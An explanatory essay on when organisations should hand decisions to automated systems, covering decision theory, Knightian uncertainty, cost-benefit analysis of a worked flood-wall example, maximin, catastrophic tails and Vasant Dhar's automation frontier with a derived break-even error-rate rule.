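# When to let automated systems decide: predictable and unpredictable outcomes

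## What it means to know a decision's outcomes in advance

Automated decision-making is the use of a machine or a written procedure to settle cases that a person would otherwise settle one at a time. The systems range from points formulas on paper, like those lenders use to grade loan applicants, to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. Banks use automated systems to stop suspicious card payments, and shops use them to reorder stock. Automating decisions usually saves time and money and sometimes reduces mistakes, but an automated system can also repeat one mistake many thousands of times before anybody notices.

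Intuitively, people should hand over decisions whose outcomes they can work out and weigh beforehand, which seems to include reordering printer paper but not going to war. But "knowing the outcomes" can mean several things, and a decision may qualify under one meaning but not another.

### The parts of a decision

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, breaks a decision into options, possible states of the world, and outcomes. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrated this with an omelet. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With three options and two states of the world (good egg, rotten egg), there are six outcomes, from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five wasted eggs. Using the saucer protects the other five eggs but leaves a little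 more washing-up.

A bank's choice about a £200 card payment has the same form. The amounts below are made up and measure the bank's gains and losses.

| | The cardholder is paying | A thief is paying |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | The sale goes through; the bank earns £1 | The thief gets the goods; the bank refunds £200 |
| **Block** | The shop turns a customer away; complaints and lost goodwill cost the bank £10 | The theft fails; the bank loses nothing |

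The rows are options, the columns are states of the world, and the cells hold outcomes. The sums of money are the values that somebody places on those outcomes, and they depend on who that person is. A cardholder stranded at a petrol station would put the cost of a wrong block well above £10.

The bank has to pick a row without knowing which column applies. It may not know the cells either, since it can hardly be sure whether a customer it turns away will close the account. Savage had the same problem with a cook who is unsure whether one bad egg spoils the whole omelet. He solved it by adding columns. The egg is either good or bad, and one bad egg either does or doesn't spoil an omelet, which makes four states. This works in general, but each yes-or-no question doubles the number of columns, so ten questions require 1,024.

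### Certainty, risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Two people can draw the same table and know very different amounts about its columns. Certainty is one extreme. For example, a bank that lets a £200 payment leave an account holding £50 knows the account will be £150 overdrawn.

The next case is risk, where the chooser can list the possible outcomes and knows their probabilities or can estimate them from a record of similar cases. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when the chooser can name the outcomes but has no well-founded probabilities for them. The term comes from Knight (1921), who argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that competition would turn any measurable risk into an ordinary cost, so lasting profit must come from something nobody can measure. Knight distinguished the two by whether one can form a "group of instances" to which the case belongs. People know or can find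 out how outcomes divide within such a group, but they can't do this when the situation is "in a high degree unique".

Knight gave three examples. A perfect die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six because of how it is made, so nobody needs to throw it repeatedly to find out. The chance that a building will burn cannot be calculated this way, but an insurer can estimate it by counting past fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few similar factories have been in a similar position. He has to rely on his judgment, and on a second judgment about how far to trust the first.

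Knight insisted that the boundaries are soft, since no two buildings are quite alike and nothing is so unusual that it resembles nothing else. With a loose enough idea of similarity, one could even count successful and failed factory extensions, though he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result. He also noted that one could group a person's past judgments across all sorts of situations and see how often that person was right. Employers do this informally with their staff. A bank can do it much more exactly with a fraud system, by counting how many of the payments the system stopped were thefts.

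By Knight's test an ordinary supermarket payment is a matter of risk, since the bank's records hold millions like it. Payments through an app that launched this morning are closer to Knightian uncertainty. The bank can still name both columns of the table, but it has no record from which to work out how often each comes up. (Some decision theorists hold that a rational person can always assign a probability to an outcome she can name, in which case the difference is only one of how good the evidence is.)

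The last grade is unawareness, in which nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Knight touched on it when he set apart events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as bad judgment. In the table above, for example, if a swindler telephones the cardholder and talks him into making a payment, the case falls into the harmless column because the cardholder himself is paying, even though it is fraud. A bank that had never heard of the trick would have no separate column for it.

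*Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty* (Mousavi and Gigerenzer, 2017) uses "uncertainty" whether people don't know the options, the consequences or the probabilities. Separate names for unknown probabilities and unknown possibilities are useful in practice. A bank that lacks a probability can start keeping records, but records help much less with a possibility nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what to record.

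### Small worlds and large ones

Savage's distinction between small and large worlds concerns the list of possible states more than their probabilities. A decision is a small world if the chooser can list all its options, states and consequences in advance, and a large world otherwise. Savage explained the idea with two proverbs. "Look before you leap", taken literally, would have a person survey every possible policy for the rest of his life, under every possible state of the world, and choose one today. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" is the advice of someone who has given up on doing that. *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a person as being in a small world if it is feasible always to look before leaping.

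Savage thought it was "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or play a game of chess by considering every possible outcome in advance. Mousavi and Gigerenzer point out that the two are impossible for different reasons. Nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic. The rules of chess fix every possible move, so in principle there are no surprises, but there are around 10<sup>120</sup> different games, more than the number of atoms in the universe, and no person or machine can search them all. Machines can still do well in some large worlds, where the outcomes can't all be listed or searched. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s by looking some way ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are.

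People cope with large worlds by reducing them to small ones, ignoring differences that seem not to matter. The bank does this when it sorts every payment into two columns. Savage admitted that he could give no criteria for choosing well which differences to ignore, and suspected that it came down to judgment and experience. Even if an automated system runs mechanically, somebody has already used judgment to decide what to leave out of its table, and the telephone swindler profits from what the bank left out.

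### Three senses of "predictable"

An outcome's predictability is how much better than chance the best available method can forecast it. In everyday talk, the word can refer to the outcome of a single case, the average over many cases, or the behaviour of the system that makes the decisions. People easily switch between these meanings, which causes a good deal of disagreement about automation.

Insurance shows that an average can be predictable when single cases are not. Suppose a million houses each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year. The insurer has almost no idea which will burn, but it expects 1,000 fires, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), or about 32, where *n* is the number of houses and *p* is the chance for each. The total will therefore lie between roughly 940 and 1,060 in nineteen years out of twenty, so the insurer can set its premiums with some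 confidence. A village of 1,000 houses with the same chance of fire will average one fire a year, but it will have none in more than a third of years and three or more in about one year in twelve. Knight borrowed another example from the economist von Mangoldt. Champagne makers cannot tell which bottles will burst, but the share that bursts is so steady that they treat the breakage as a cost of production, like labour.

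This holds only if the estimated chances are about right and the cases are largely independent of one another. Houses are not independent when a fire spreads through a whole city. For the first condition, it helps to separate uncertainty that more information can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a coin: no analysis will reveal how a fair coin will land on the next toss, but experiments can show whether the coin is fair. Similarly, insurers can estimate the average more accurately by collecting records, but they can predict the fate of an individual house little better than before.

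People can know exactly what a system will do without being able to predict the outcome of a single decision or the average outcome of many. For example, a trading program might have one fixed rule, to sell any share that has fallen ten per cent below its purchase price. Anyone can work out beforehand what the program will do at any given price, but what the rule earns depends on the market. It saves money while falling shares tend to keep falling, but when they start to recover, it repeatedly sells near the lowest price. If the market changes from one pattern to the other, past results no longer indicate what the next trade will bring or what the rule will earn over the coming year. This is an example of distribution shift, in which new cases differ from those used to build or test a system.

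Knight listed four ways action goes wrong: people misperceive the present, misjudge what would happen if they did nothing, misjudge what their own action will change, and fail to carry out the action as they intended. He remarked in passing that "machines, generally speaking, do not make mistakes". For a program with a fixed rule, this is roughly true of the fourth error, but carrying out the rule correctly does not prevent the first three.

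A system's average results can also be predictable when a human supervisor cannot usefully predict its behaviour. For example, a bank may judge card payments with a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers to fit past examples. Employees may be unable to anticipate the network's judgement of a given payment without running it, but the bank can test it on 100,000 old payments and count the errors. If next month's payments resemble the old ones, the bank can predict the network's average error rate.

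### Programmed decisions and degrees of delegation

In 1960, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon distinguished between programmed and non-programmed decisions, a distinction that people often confuse with predictability. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and an organisation has a definite procedure for it, and non-programmed to the extent that it is new and someone has to think it through. An OpenStax textbook section, *What is the difference between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions?*, gives deciding how much raw material to order as an example of a programmed decision, because managers know the relevant criteria or can estimate them reasonably well.

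A decision can be programmed without a computer. *The Impact of Computers on Management* describes how a large manufacturer prepared its payroll before computers arrived. The firm specified the steps and assigned people to perform them in order, and in this way "the task becomes programmed". Payroll also has nearly certain outcomes, but not every programmed decision does. The trading rule above is as thoroughly programmed as any payroll, and its results are unpredictable. If a decision is programmed, a machine could probably make it, but that does not mean the decision would turn out well.

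Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person deciding the individual case, and it comes in degrees. A bank's system may only advise, by showing a clerk a fraud score and letting her decide whether to block the payment. It may instead block the payment itself but let the clerk release the money if she disagrees. Replacing the system's decision with a person's own in this way is called an override. Under full automation, the block stands and no clerk sees it. An arrangement that allows overrides can become close to full automation, because the system's decision takes effect whenever the clerk does nothing. If the system blocks a thousand payments an hour, she can review very few of them, and her power to override has little effect.

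Organisations also delegate within limits. In the example that Dent and colleagues use, a commodity trader may change positions up to an agreed limit, a change to the limit requires someone more senior, and a change in the firm's risk policy may have to go to the board. The same scheme suits a machine, which might block payments up to £500 and pass larger ones to a person. Whoever sets that limit is making a decision too. Savage proposed to treat the choice of a policy as one decision, with its own options and outcomes, however many separate actions follow from it. Delegation fits this description well, because the bank decides once who or what will judge all payments of a certain sort.

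### Safer than what?

Every way of deciding about card payments makes some errors, so "safe" is more useful as a relative term. A system is safer if it leads to smaller losses than the alternative would on the same cases. That alternative may be a trained clerk, a tired clerk, an older formula, or no check at all, in which case every payment goes through. Leaving things as they are is also a choice, and Dent and colleagues make the same point about organisations that review their results and then do nothing.

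An estimate of a decision's losses has to include rare large ones as well as the average. Knight thought that a sensible person hardly ever treats a decision as wholly isolated, since gains and losses on different occasions partly cancel out, but he made an exception for decisions that put one's entire fortune or life at stake. He also thought it better, other things equal, for a hundred people to lose a thousand dollars each than for one of them to lose a hundred thousand, even though the average loss across the group is the same.

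This point matters especially for automated systems, because a single program that judges every payment will make the same mistake wherever the same circumstances arise. A hundred clerks make different mistakes, so the total stays fairly steady, much as it does with the insurer's houses. Suppose, with invented figures again, that clerks handle a million doubtful payments a year and their errors cost an average of £2 per payment, or £2 million in total. A program halves that to £1 million, but each year there is a one-in-fifty chance of a fault that costs £30 million before anyone stops it. The fault adds an average of £600,000 a year, so the program is still cheaper on average, at £1.6 million. But the chance of at least one such fault within twenty years is about one in three. A bank with £20 million in reserve might reasonably keep its clerks, or at least refuse to run the program until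 it can cap the damage from a single fault.

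## Cost-benefit analysis as the model of a decision weighed in advance

A bank that compares how many pounds it loses each year to its clerks' errors and to a program's is doing a small cost-benefit analysis. In the full method, people put a money value on every good or bad effect of each option and choose the option with the highest total. Governments use it for roads, dams and limits on pollution. It is probably the most fully developed method for weighing a decision in advance, so it is a good example for examining how much of such a decision a machine could take over.

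### From flood control to Circular A-4

In the 1840s the French engineer Jules Dupuit proposed measuring what a bridge or a road was worth to the public by the most that each user would pay for it. The method entered American law with the Flood Control Act of 1936, in which Congress declared that the federal government should take part in flood works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. The Army's engineers then had to find ways to calculate both.

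Presidents later extended the comparison to regulations. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, dates the present duty to 1993, when President Clinton ordered federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules. The detailed guidance is Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003 and rewrote in November 2023. In an executive order, the White House (2025) then directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, which OMB did in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB explained in a memo on the 2003 version that it requires agencies to formally analyze probabilities for rules with an impact of more than a billion dollars.

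### A flood wall, step by step

Suppose a riverside town is considering a flood wall, with invented figures. The analyst first lists the options, which here are to build the wall or not. A real analysis would also include a lower wall, a warning system and moving the houses. She then lists the consequences. The wall costs £3 million now, lasts thirty years and stops every flood. Without it, each flood does £8 million of damage.

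Next she assigns probabilities. If the chance of a flood is 2% a year, the expected damage is 0.02 × £8 million, or £160,000 a year. The damage is already in pounds only because somebody has put a price on spoiled carpets, lost working days and the risk that someone drowns.

She also has to compare money spent now with losses avoided later. At an interest rate of 3%, £100 today grows to £103 in a year, so a loss of £103 next year counts as £100 today. This is called discounting. A loss *t* years ahead is divided by 1.03<sup>*t*</sup>, and adding up thirty years of £1 losses gives (1 − 1.03<sup>−30</sup>) / 0.03, or about £19.60. With *p* as the yearly chance of a flood, the wall's net benefit in millions of pounds is therefore

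*p* × 8 × 19.6 − 3.

OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, an older guide to public projects, uses this kind of total, the net present value, as the standard test. Under that test, the town should build if the total is above zero.

| Yearly chance of a flood | Damage avoided over 30 years, discounted | Net benefit of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £1.57 million | −£1.43 million |
| 2% | £3.14 million | +£0.14 million |
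| 4% | £6.27 million | +£3.27 million |

Once somebody has filled in the inputs, a spreadsheet can calculate the result and pick the option, and it could do the same for ten thousand towns in a second. But the choice depends on the chance of a flood, which somebody has to estimate first. The wall breaks even if that chance is 3 / (8 × 19.6), or about 1.9% a year, and if the true chance is close to that, a small error in the estimate can reverse the decision.

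The town's records may not help much. Suppose they cover fifty years and show one flood, so that the obvious estimate of the yearly chance is 2%. The probability of seeing exactly one flood in fifty years is 37% if the true chance is 2%, 31% if it is 1%, and 27% if it is 4%. The record is hardly better evidence for any one of these than for the others, yet the wall is a clear waste of money at 1% and a bargain at 4%. New building upstream could also make the last fifty years a poor guide to the next thirty.

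The discount rate matters nearly as much, and no one can find the right one by measuring the river. Under the 2003 circular, agencies show their results at both 3% and 7%, whereas the 2023 version had lowered the main rate to 2%. The town's wall needs a flood chance of about 3.0% to break even at a 7% rate, but only 1.7% at a 2% rate. A town with a 2% chance of flooding would therefore build the wall at the lower rates, but would lose about £1 million by building it at 7%.

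### What the sum takes for granted

The analyst could calculate a total because she treated the town as a small world, with every outcome on her list. A real wall might push the water onto a village downstream. If nobody lists that outcome, the later steps won't add it, and the total will look just as exact without it. Farber (2026) argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that American agencies make bad decisions through this kind of omission, because they overlook key benefits of the regulations they are repealing.

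The analyst also has to value a flooded kitchen, a lost day's wages and a death on a single scale. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, explains that American agencies typically base these values on private willingness to pay. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, so the analyst values a life saved at £2 million. Rich people can pay more than poor people for the same safety, so officials have to decide whether to use one figure for everyone.

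In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would stop putting money values on some of the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for other techniques. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency thought its money figures had seemed more certain than they were. It would still estimate the cuts in emissions. Critics said that it had priced human life at zero dollars. The agency may well be right about false precision, but if the total still includes costs without those health benefits, anyone who bases a decision on it is treating the benefits as worthless.

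Finally, people have to agree on whose losses count. The 1936 Act covered benefits to anyone, but a village downstream may lie in another country, and some of the people the wall will protect are not yet born. Agreement is hardest when a rule mainly moves money from one group to another. A £100 benefit payment costs taxpayers £100, so a plain sum comes to about zero, even if the recipient needs the money far more than those who paid. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, quoted by Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, argue that the analysis the White House requires gives no useful guidance on many tax and transfer rules.

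### When the probabilities are missing

Analysts often don't need an exact probability. If hydrologists can say only that the town's yearly chance of flooding is between 2.5% and 5%, the town should build, because that whole range is above the 1.9% threshold. If the range is 0.5% to 1.5%, it should not. Finding the threshold and asking whether the true probability is above or below it is called break-even analysis.

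Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this technique for what he calls bounded uncertainty, where experts can give a range but no probabilities within it. He imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having wherever in that range the benefits fall. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) discusses the same technique as a way to handle benefits that economists do not know how to price. At a 1% chance of flooding, the wall falls £1.43 million short of breaking even, and the council can ask whether sparing residents the fear of a flood is worth that much.

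But the threshold may fall within the range, as it does here with 1% to 4%. The council then knows which fact it needs and still doesn't have it. Sunstein concedes that break-even analysis can't help decide whether to allow a new technology if its costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

When the probabilities are unknown, one option is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, a rule known as the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary. In the town's case, the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. If they are "flood" and "no flood", the rule gives a 50% chance of a flood next year. Splitting "flood" into "small flood" and "large flood" raises the chance to 67%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the river.

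Some economists deny that probabilities are ever missing. Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. On this view, if the council refuses to build the wall, we can infer that it thinks the chance of a flood is below 1.9%. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strange noises, and an observer could infer probabilities from those too. That does not make the probabilities well founded. It would be odd for the council to build a wall because of a number that only restates its own inclination, and the same caution applies to a program that returns a probability for any case it is given.

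When nobody can defend any probability, some people use the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the chances, most people would take B.

The town's worst case is £8 million of damage without a wall and the £3 million bill with one, so maximin favours building. It would favour building even if the yearly chance of a flood were one in a million, when the wall would prevent about £157 of expected damage over its whole life. Defenders can fairly reply that the rule is meant only for cases where nobody knows the chance. But even in those cases, adding one possible outcome can reverse the recommendation, because it depends only on the worst outcome. If the wall might break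 in a flood, the worst case with a wall becomes £11 million, and maximin favours doing nothing.

The political philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, recommended it only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions, adding that the threat must be realistic, and thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met them.

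Sunstein says the maximin rule risks being trivial when these conditions hold, since anyone would avoid a catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing. In real disputes, it usually costs a lot. Strict rules on modified crops, for example, might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. A society that spent heavily to remove each of a thousand conceivable catastrophes might also have nothing left for ordinary hazards with a 90% chance of happening. But Sunstein rejects the common complaint that only someone with an infinite fear of loss would follow maximin, because the complaint assumes that the chooser has probabilities that are missing. In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but allowed that it is attractive under certain conditions.

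The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes a stronger version of the precautionary principle than Gardiner's. This version applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even a minor or reversible one, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. But precautions carry risks too. The town cannot prove that its wall will never break or flood a neighbour, and it cannot prove that it will be safe without one, so the principle, taken strictly, forbids both building the wall and going without it.

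Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit analysis of caution. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would give up by ruling it out. Suppose allowing a technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, but a country that can easily bear a $10 million loss should probably take the chance. He thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, since experts can usually give at least a range. He finds strong protective measures reasonable where a catastrophe is possible and waiting for better evidence would be imprudent, but he admits that decision theory does not require that judgment.

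### Catastrophic tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that rare disasters can undermine a cost-benefit analysis even when the analyst supplies probabilities. Suppose the town's floods come in several sizes, with a yearly chance of 1% for £8 million of damage, 0.5% for £16 million, 0.25% for £32 million and so on, the chance halving each time the damage doubles. Each size then adds £80,000 to the expected yearly damage. An analyst who lists only the smallest floods finds that the wall's costs exceed its benefits by £1.43 million. If she adds the next size, the benefits exceed the costs by £0.14 million, and every further size adds another £1.57 million to the benefits.

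Usually an analyst can ignore extreme cases beyond some point, because their chances shrink much faster than their damage grows. When they don't, the answer depends on where she stops counting. For a town, she can stop at the loss of everything in it, since a flood can't destroy more than that. Weitzman thought nobody could set such a limit for climate change, which was his concern.

Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of outcomes falls relatively slowly as they become more extreme (in Weitzman's definition, more slowly than exponentially). Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally when people estimate the chance of disasters outside their experience. The data contain few or no such events, so even a careful analyst remains unsure about the numbers that govern them, and this uncertainty makes extremes more probable in her forecast. He used 22 studies of how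 far the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, with a rough allowance for gases released by thawing ground, to estimate a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He described these estimates as "wildly uncertain".

In Weitzman's model, as in most of economics, an extra pound matters more to people the poorer they are. Combined with a fat tail, this assumption makes the expected value of setting aside one more pound for the future infinite, which can't be used to set a budget. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to assign a value to avoiding the end of civilisation, and his results depended critically on that value.

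William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, pointed out that the infinite result requires a special combination of fat tails and strong aversion to risk. It also assumes that people treat a tiny chance of total ruin as infinitely bad, which is hard to believe, since they risk death by crossing a road to buy a newspaper. But Weitzman's argument is troubling even without the infinite result. If nobody can put a limit on the damage, the total may depend mainly on the outcomes for which there is least evidence, and automating the calculation doesn't change that.

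### Values that no calculation settles

Some critics would object to the sum even if every probability in it were right. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguished deciding, a calculation that could in principle be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment about what is worth having. On this view, the spreadsheet can decide about the flood wall only after somebody has chosen how to weigh a child's drowning against £3 million of the town's money.

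Other critics doubt that anyone should make that comparison in money. Mondaq's article notes that Congress told the EPA in the Clean Air Act to set air pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against a money value for health, perhaps because people recoil from putting a price on life.

The usual reply is that people can settle the values beforehand and leave a machine to apply them. A transport ministry can fix one value for a life saved and use it at every road junction in the country. This has advantages over leaving each engineer to follow his conscience, because the figure is the same for everyone and the public can see and debate it. The values do not have to be prices. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people, asked how to distribute goods, preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum. A program can apply a minimum as easily as a price, for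 example by finding the cheapest flood defences that leave no household with more than a 1% yearly chance of flooding.

 

This reply works well for conflicts that people have foreseen, but less well for others. If the best line for the wall runs through a cemetery and the ministry's table has no entry for graves, the program will give them no weight, and a person has to notice before digging starts. People also discover some of their values only when a case forces them to choose. Weizenbaum's contrast therefore allows machines to apply values, provided that people supply them and reconsider them when a new kind of case comes up. The argument for delegating decisions whose errors do little harm also depends on this, because people have to judge how harmful an error is.

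### Governments that use AI for the analysis

Governments have begun to try AI on this kind of work, though the published examples mostly involve drafting and checking documents rather than estimating costs and benefits. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises the government's assessments of new regulations, described several months of trials. AI tools searched hundreds of the committee's past opinions faster and more thoroughly than staff could, and produced acceptable first drafts of routine documents. But they were poor at judging an assessment's quality. The system objected to everything under one set of instructions and missed real gaps under a more lenient set.

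The committee concluded that AI could check whether an assessment had followed the Treasury's official method, but not whether its assumptions were defensible in the circumstances. In the town's case, such a tool would confirm that the analyst had discounted correctly but miss that the 2% flood chance was out of date. The committee published no error rates and said the work still needs people "at least for now", so its conclusion reflects early experience more than a measured limit.

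*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes reported plans at the US Department of Transportation to write proposed rules with Google's Gemini, and a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. Mike Horton, the transport department's former acting chief AI officer, compared his department's plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether an agency has used AI. Administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling observes that agencies do not acknowledge their use of AI in specific rules and that AI-written text can pass undetected, according to her abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

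The economist James Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that if agencies' incentives stay as they are, AI may make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. For example, an official who already wants the flood wall could easily have a program try different flood probabilities and discount rates until the total turns positive, then have it write a persuasive defence of the combination that worked.

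## The first view: delegate when the expected cost of errors is low enough

An organisation can decide whether to hand a decision to a machine by multiplying the harm an error would do by the chance of one, much as a town could judge a flood wall by multiplying the damage from a flood by its probability. On this view, accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system is good enough, because the harm from an error also matters. A system that is right 99% of the time may be unfit to land an airliner, while one that barely beats guessing may be good enough to choose which advertisement to show.

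Vasant Dhar's *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016) proposed a general test: delegate a decision when the expected cost of errors is low enough. Dhar, a professor at New York University, had worked for 25 years on prediction systems for finance, healthcare, education and sport. He later told Gerry Baker, a Wall Street Journal podcast host, that he had once wondered why he trusted an algorithm with his money but hesitated to trust one with his health or to let go of the wheel in a driverless car. Accuracy couldn't explain the difference, because by his rough estimates his high-frequency trading program won 51 or 52% of its trades, while medical systems might be right 75 to 80% of the time and driverless cars well over 99.99%. He trusted the trading program, the least accurate of the three, because a wrong trade would lose him a little money, whereas a missed cancer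 or a crash could kill him.

A trader can tolerate many errors because a slight edge adds up over many trades. If a program wins 52% of its trades, and each trade gains or loses the same small sum, it has about a three-in-five chance of being ahead after 100 trades. After 10,000 independent trades, it is almost certain to be ahead, ignoring fees. A patient can't spread risk this way because they have only one body.

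### Dhar's map

Dhar drew each kind of decision as a point on a map. The point's position from left to right shows how predictable the decision is with the best current systems, and its height shows the cost of an error, in money or some other unit. He described several decisions as they stood in 2016.

| Decision | Predictability | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Slightly better than a coin toss | Low |
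| Spam filtering | Fairly high, though filters still make many mistakes | Low |
| Predicting diabetes | Too many errors, both missed cases and false alarms | High: a missed case can end in the loss of a limb |
| Driving a car | Very high, because engineers understand the physics well | Very high |

A line that Dhar called the automation frontier slopes upward to the right across the map, because a decision with a higher cost per error needs higher predictability before anyone should automate it. Machines can take the decisions below the line, and people should keep the ones above it. High-frequency trading and online advertising were already below the line. Diabetes prediction was above it, so doctors still had to judge each patient's risk.

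Decisions can cross the frontier in either direction. More data and better algorithms move a decision to the right. Dhar thought that genetic and other personal data might do this for diabetes. In the interview with Baker, he also gave an example from his own treatment. Two experienced urologists could not explain one of his test results, and he blamed the lack of systematic records. He wanted a doctor to tell him what had happened to the thousands of earlier patients with results like his. Medicine may therefore be less predictable than it could be simply because nobody systematically records outcomes.

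Regulation and public attitudes move a decision up or down the map. Dhar suggested that laws limiting the liability of driverless cars could help an insurance market to develop and so lower the cost of an error. But the vertical axis doesn't specify who bears that cost, which is a weakness. A cap on liability makes a crash cheaper for the carmaker without making the pedestrian's injuries any less severe. Dhar's treatment of military drones has the same problem. He counted a bombed hospital as a very costly error, but added that people tolerate more mistakes in war than on suburban roads and that a drone spares its pilot the danger. The drone would presumably be much higher on the map if the cost were judged from the position of the hospital's patients.

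Driverless cars have advanced a long way since 2016. Waymo, which began as a Google project, now sells driverless rides in several American cities, and its own researchers have reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on comparable roads. Automation in medicine has advanced more slowly and on narrower tasks. In 2018 the American drug regulator, the FDA, approved a program that examines photographs of diabetic patients' eyes and decides, without a doctor reading the image, whether to refer them to a specialist. That decision is a good candidate for automation by Dhar's test because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary appointment, though a patient whose disease is missed could lose some of her sight.

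Dhar thought the biggest difficulty was probably edge cases, situations that are new to the machine. His example was a minor accident in early 2016, when one of Google's driverless cars pulled out to get around some sandbags and hit the side of a bus. He argued that people apply common sense to strange situations, but nobody can be sure what a machine has learned or how it will act in them, and the outcome could be much worse. The greater this uncertainty, the more he favoured leaving the decision with a person. He assumed that people do better than machines in such cases, which is open to dispute.

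Dhar's 2025 book *Thinking with Machines* turns the map into a "trust heatmap" with the same two axes and frontier. He writes that trusting an algorithm means deciding either that errors are rare enough for their cost to be tolerable, or that their cost is low enough for people to accept more of them. Acronym's *BTS*, a newsletter post about the book, quotes Dhar as saying that 2025 may turn out to be an inflection point for driverless cars. The post also describes how improving a product can make it riskier. Chatbots that seem more empathetic may attract more users, but they also raise the risk that some users develop delusions.

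MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, has since produced a similar chart for AI agents, with ambiguity and risk as its axes. It is based on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies. Charts like these are useful for starting a discussion, but managers still have to decide where on the chart to stop delegating.

### The rule behind the frontier

Dhar gave no formula for his frontier, but one follows from a few assumptions. Suppose a bank can let either a program or a clerk decide each case. The program is wrong in a proportion *p* of cases and the clerk in a proportion *h*. Every error costs *L*, whoever makes it, and the clerk's time costs *c* per case, while the program costs almost nothing to run. On average, a case then costs *pL* if the program decides it and *hL* + *c* if the clerk does. The bank should delegate if

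*pL* < *hL* + *c*, or equivalently *p* < *h* + *c*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the highest error rate that the bank should accept from the program. Suppose the clerk is wrong 1% of the time and costs £4 per case.

| Cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate for the program |
|---|---|
| £10 | 41% |
| £100 | 5% |
| £1,000 | 1.4% |
| £10,000 | 1.04% |
| £1,000,000 | 1.0004% |

The £100 row is easy to check by counting. Over 10,000 cases, the clerk makes 100 errors, which cost £10,000, and her time costs £40,000, for a total of £50,000. A program with a 5% error rate makes 500 errors, which cost the same amount. If each error cost £10,000, the program's errors would cost £5 million, while the clerk's errors and wages would cost only £1.04 million.

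When errors cost little, the program can be much worse than the clerk and still be the better choice, because the bank saves her wages. As the stakes rise, her wages become trivial next to the cost of errors, and the limit on the program's error rate falls towards her own rate of 1%, but never below it. By this rule, the bank should delegate to any program that is at least as accurate as the clerk, however high the stakes, even though people often feel that a machine should be perfect before it takes over a decision with very high stakes.

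This standard can still be very demanding, because some people are extremely reliable. Airline crews have a fatal accident on fewer than one flight in a million, so a system that crashed once in 10,000 flights would be at least a hundred times worse, even though 99.99% of its flights would not crash.

The rule also determines the shape of Dhar's frontier. If *a* is the program's accuracy, so that *a* = 1 − *p*, the break-even line is *L* = *c*/(1 − *h* − *a*). It rises gently, then more and more steeply, and becomes vertical where the program is as accurate as the clerk. Dhar drew two possible frontiers, one straight and one curving upward, and this line has the second shape. His horizontal axis differs slightly from accuracy, however. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a program that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time without predicting anything. At £200 per theft, it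 loses an average of 20p per payment, still much less than the £4 it costs to have a clerk check each one.

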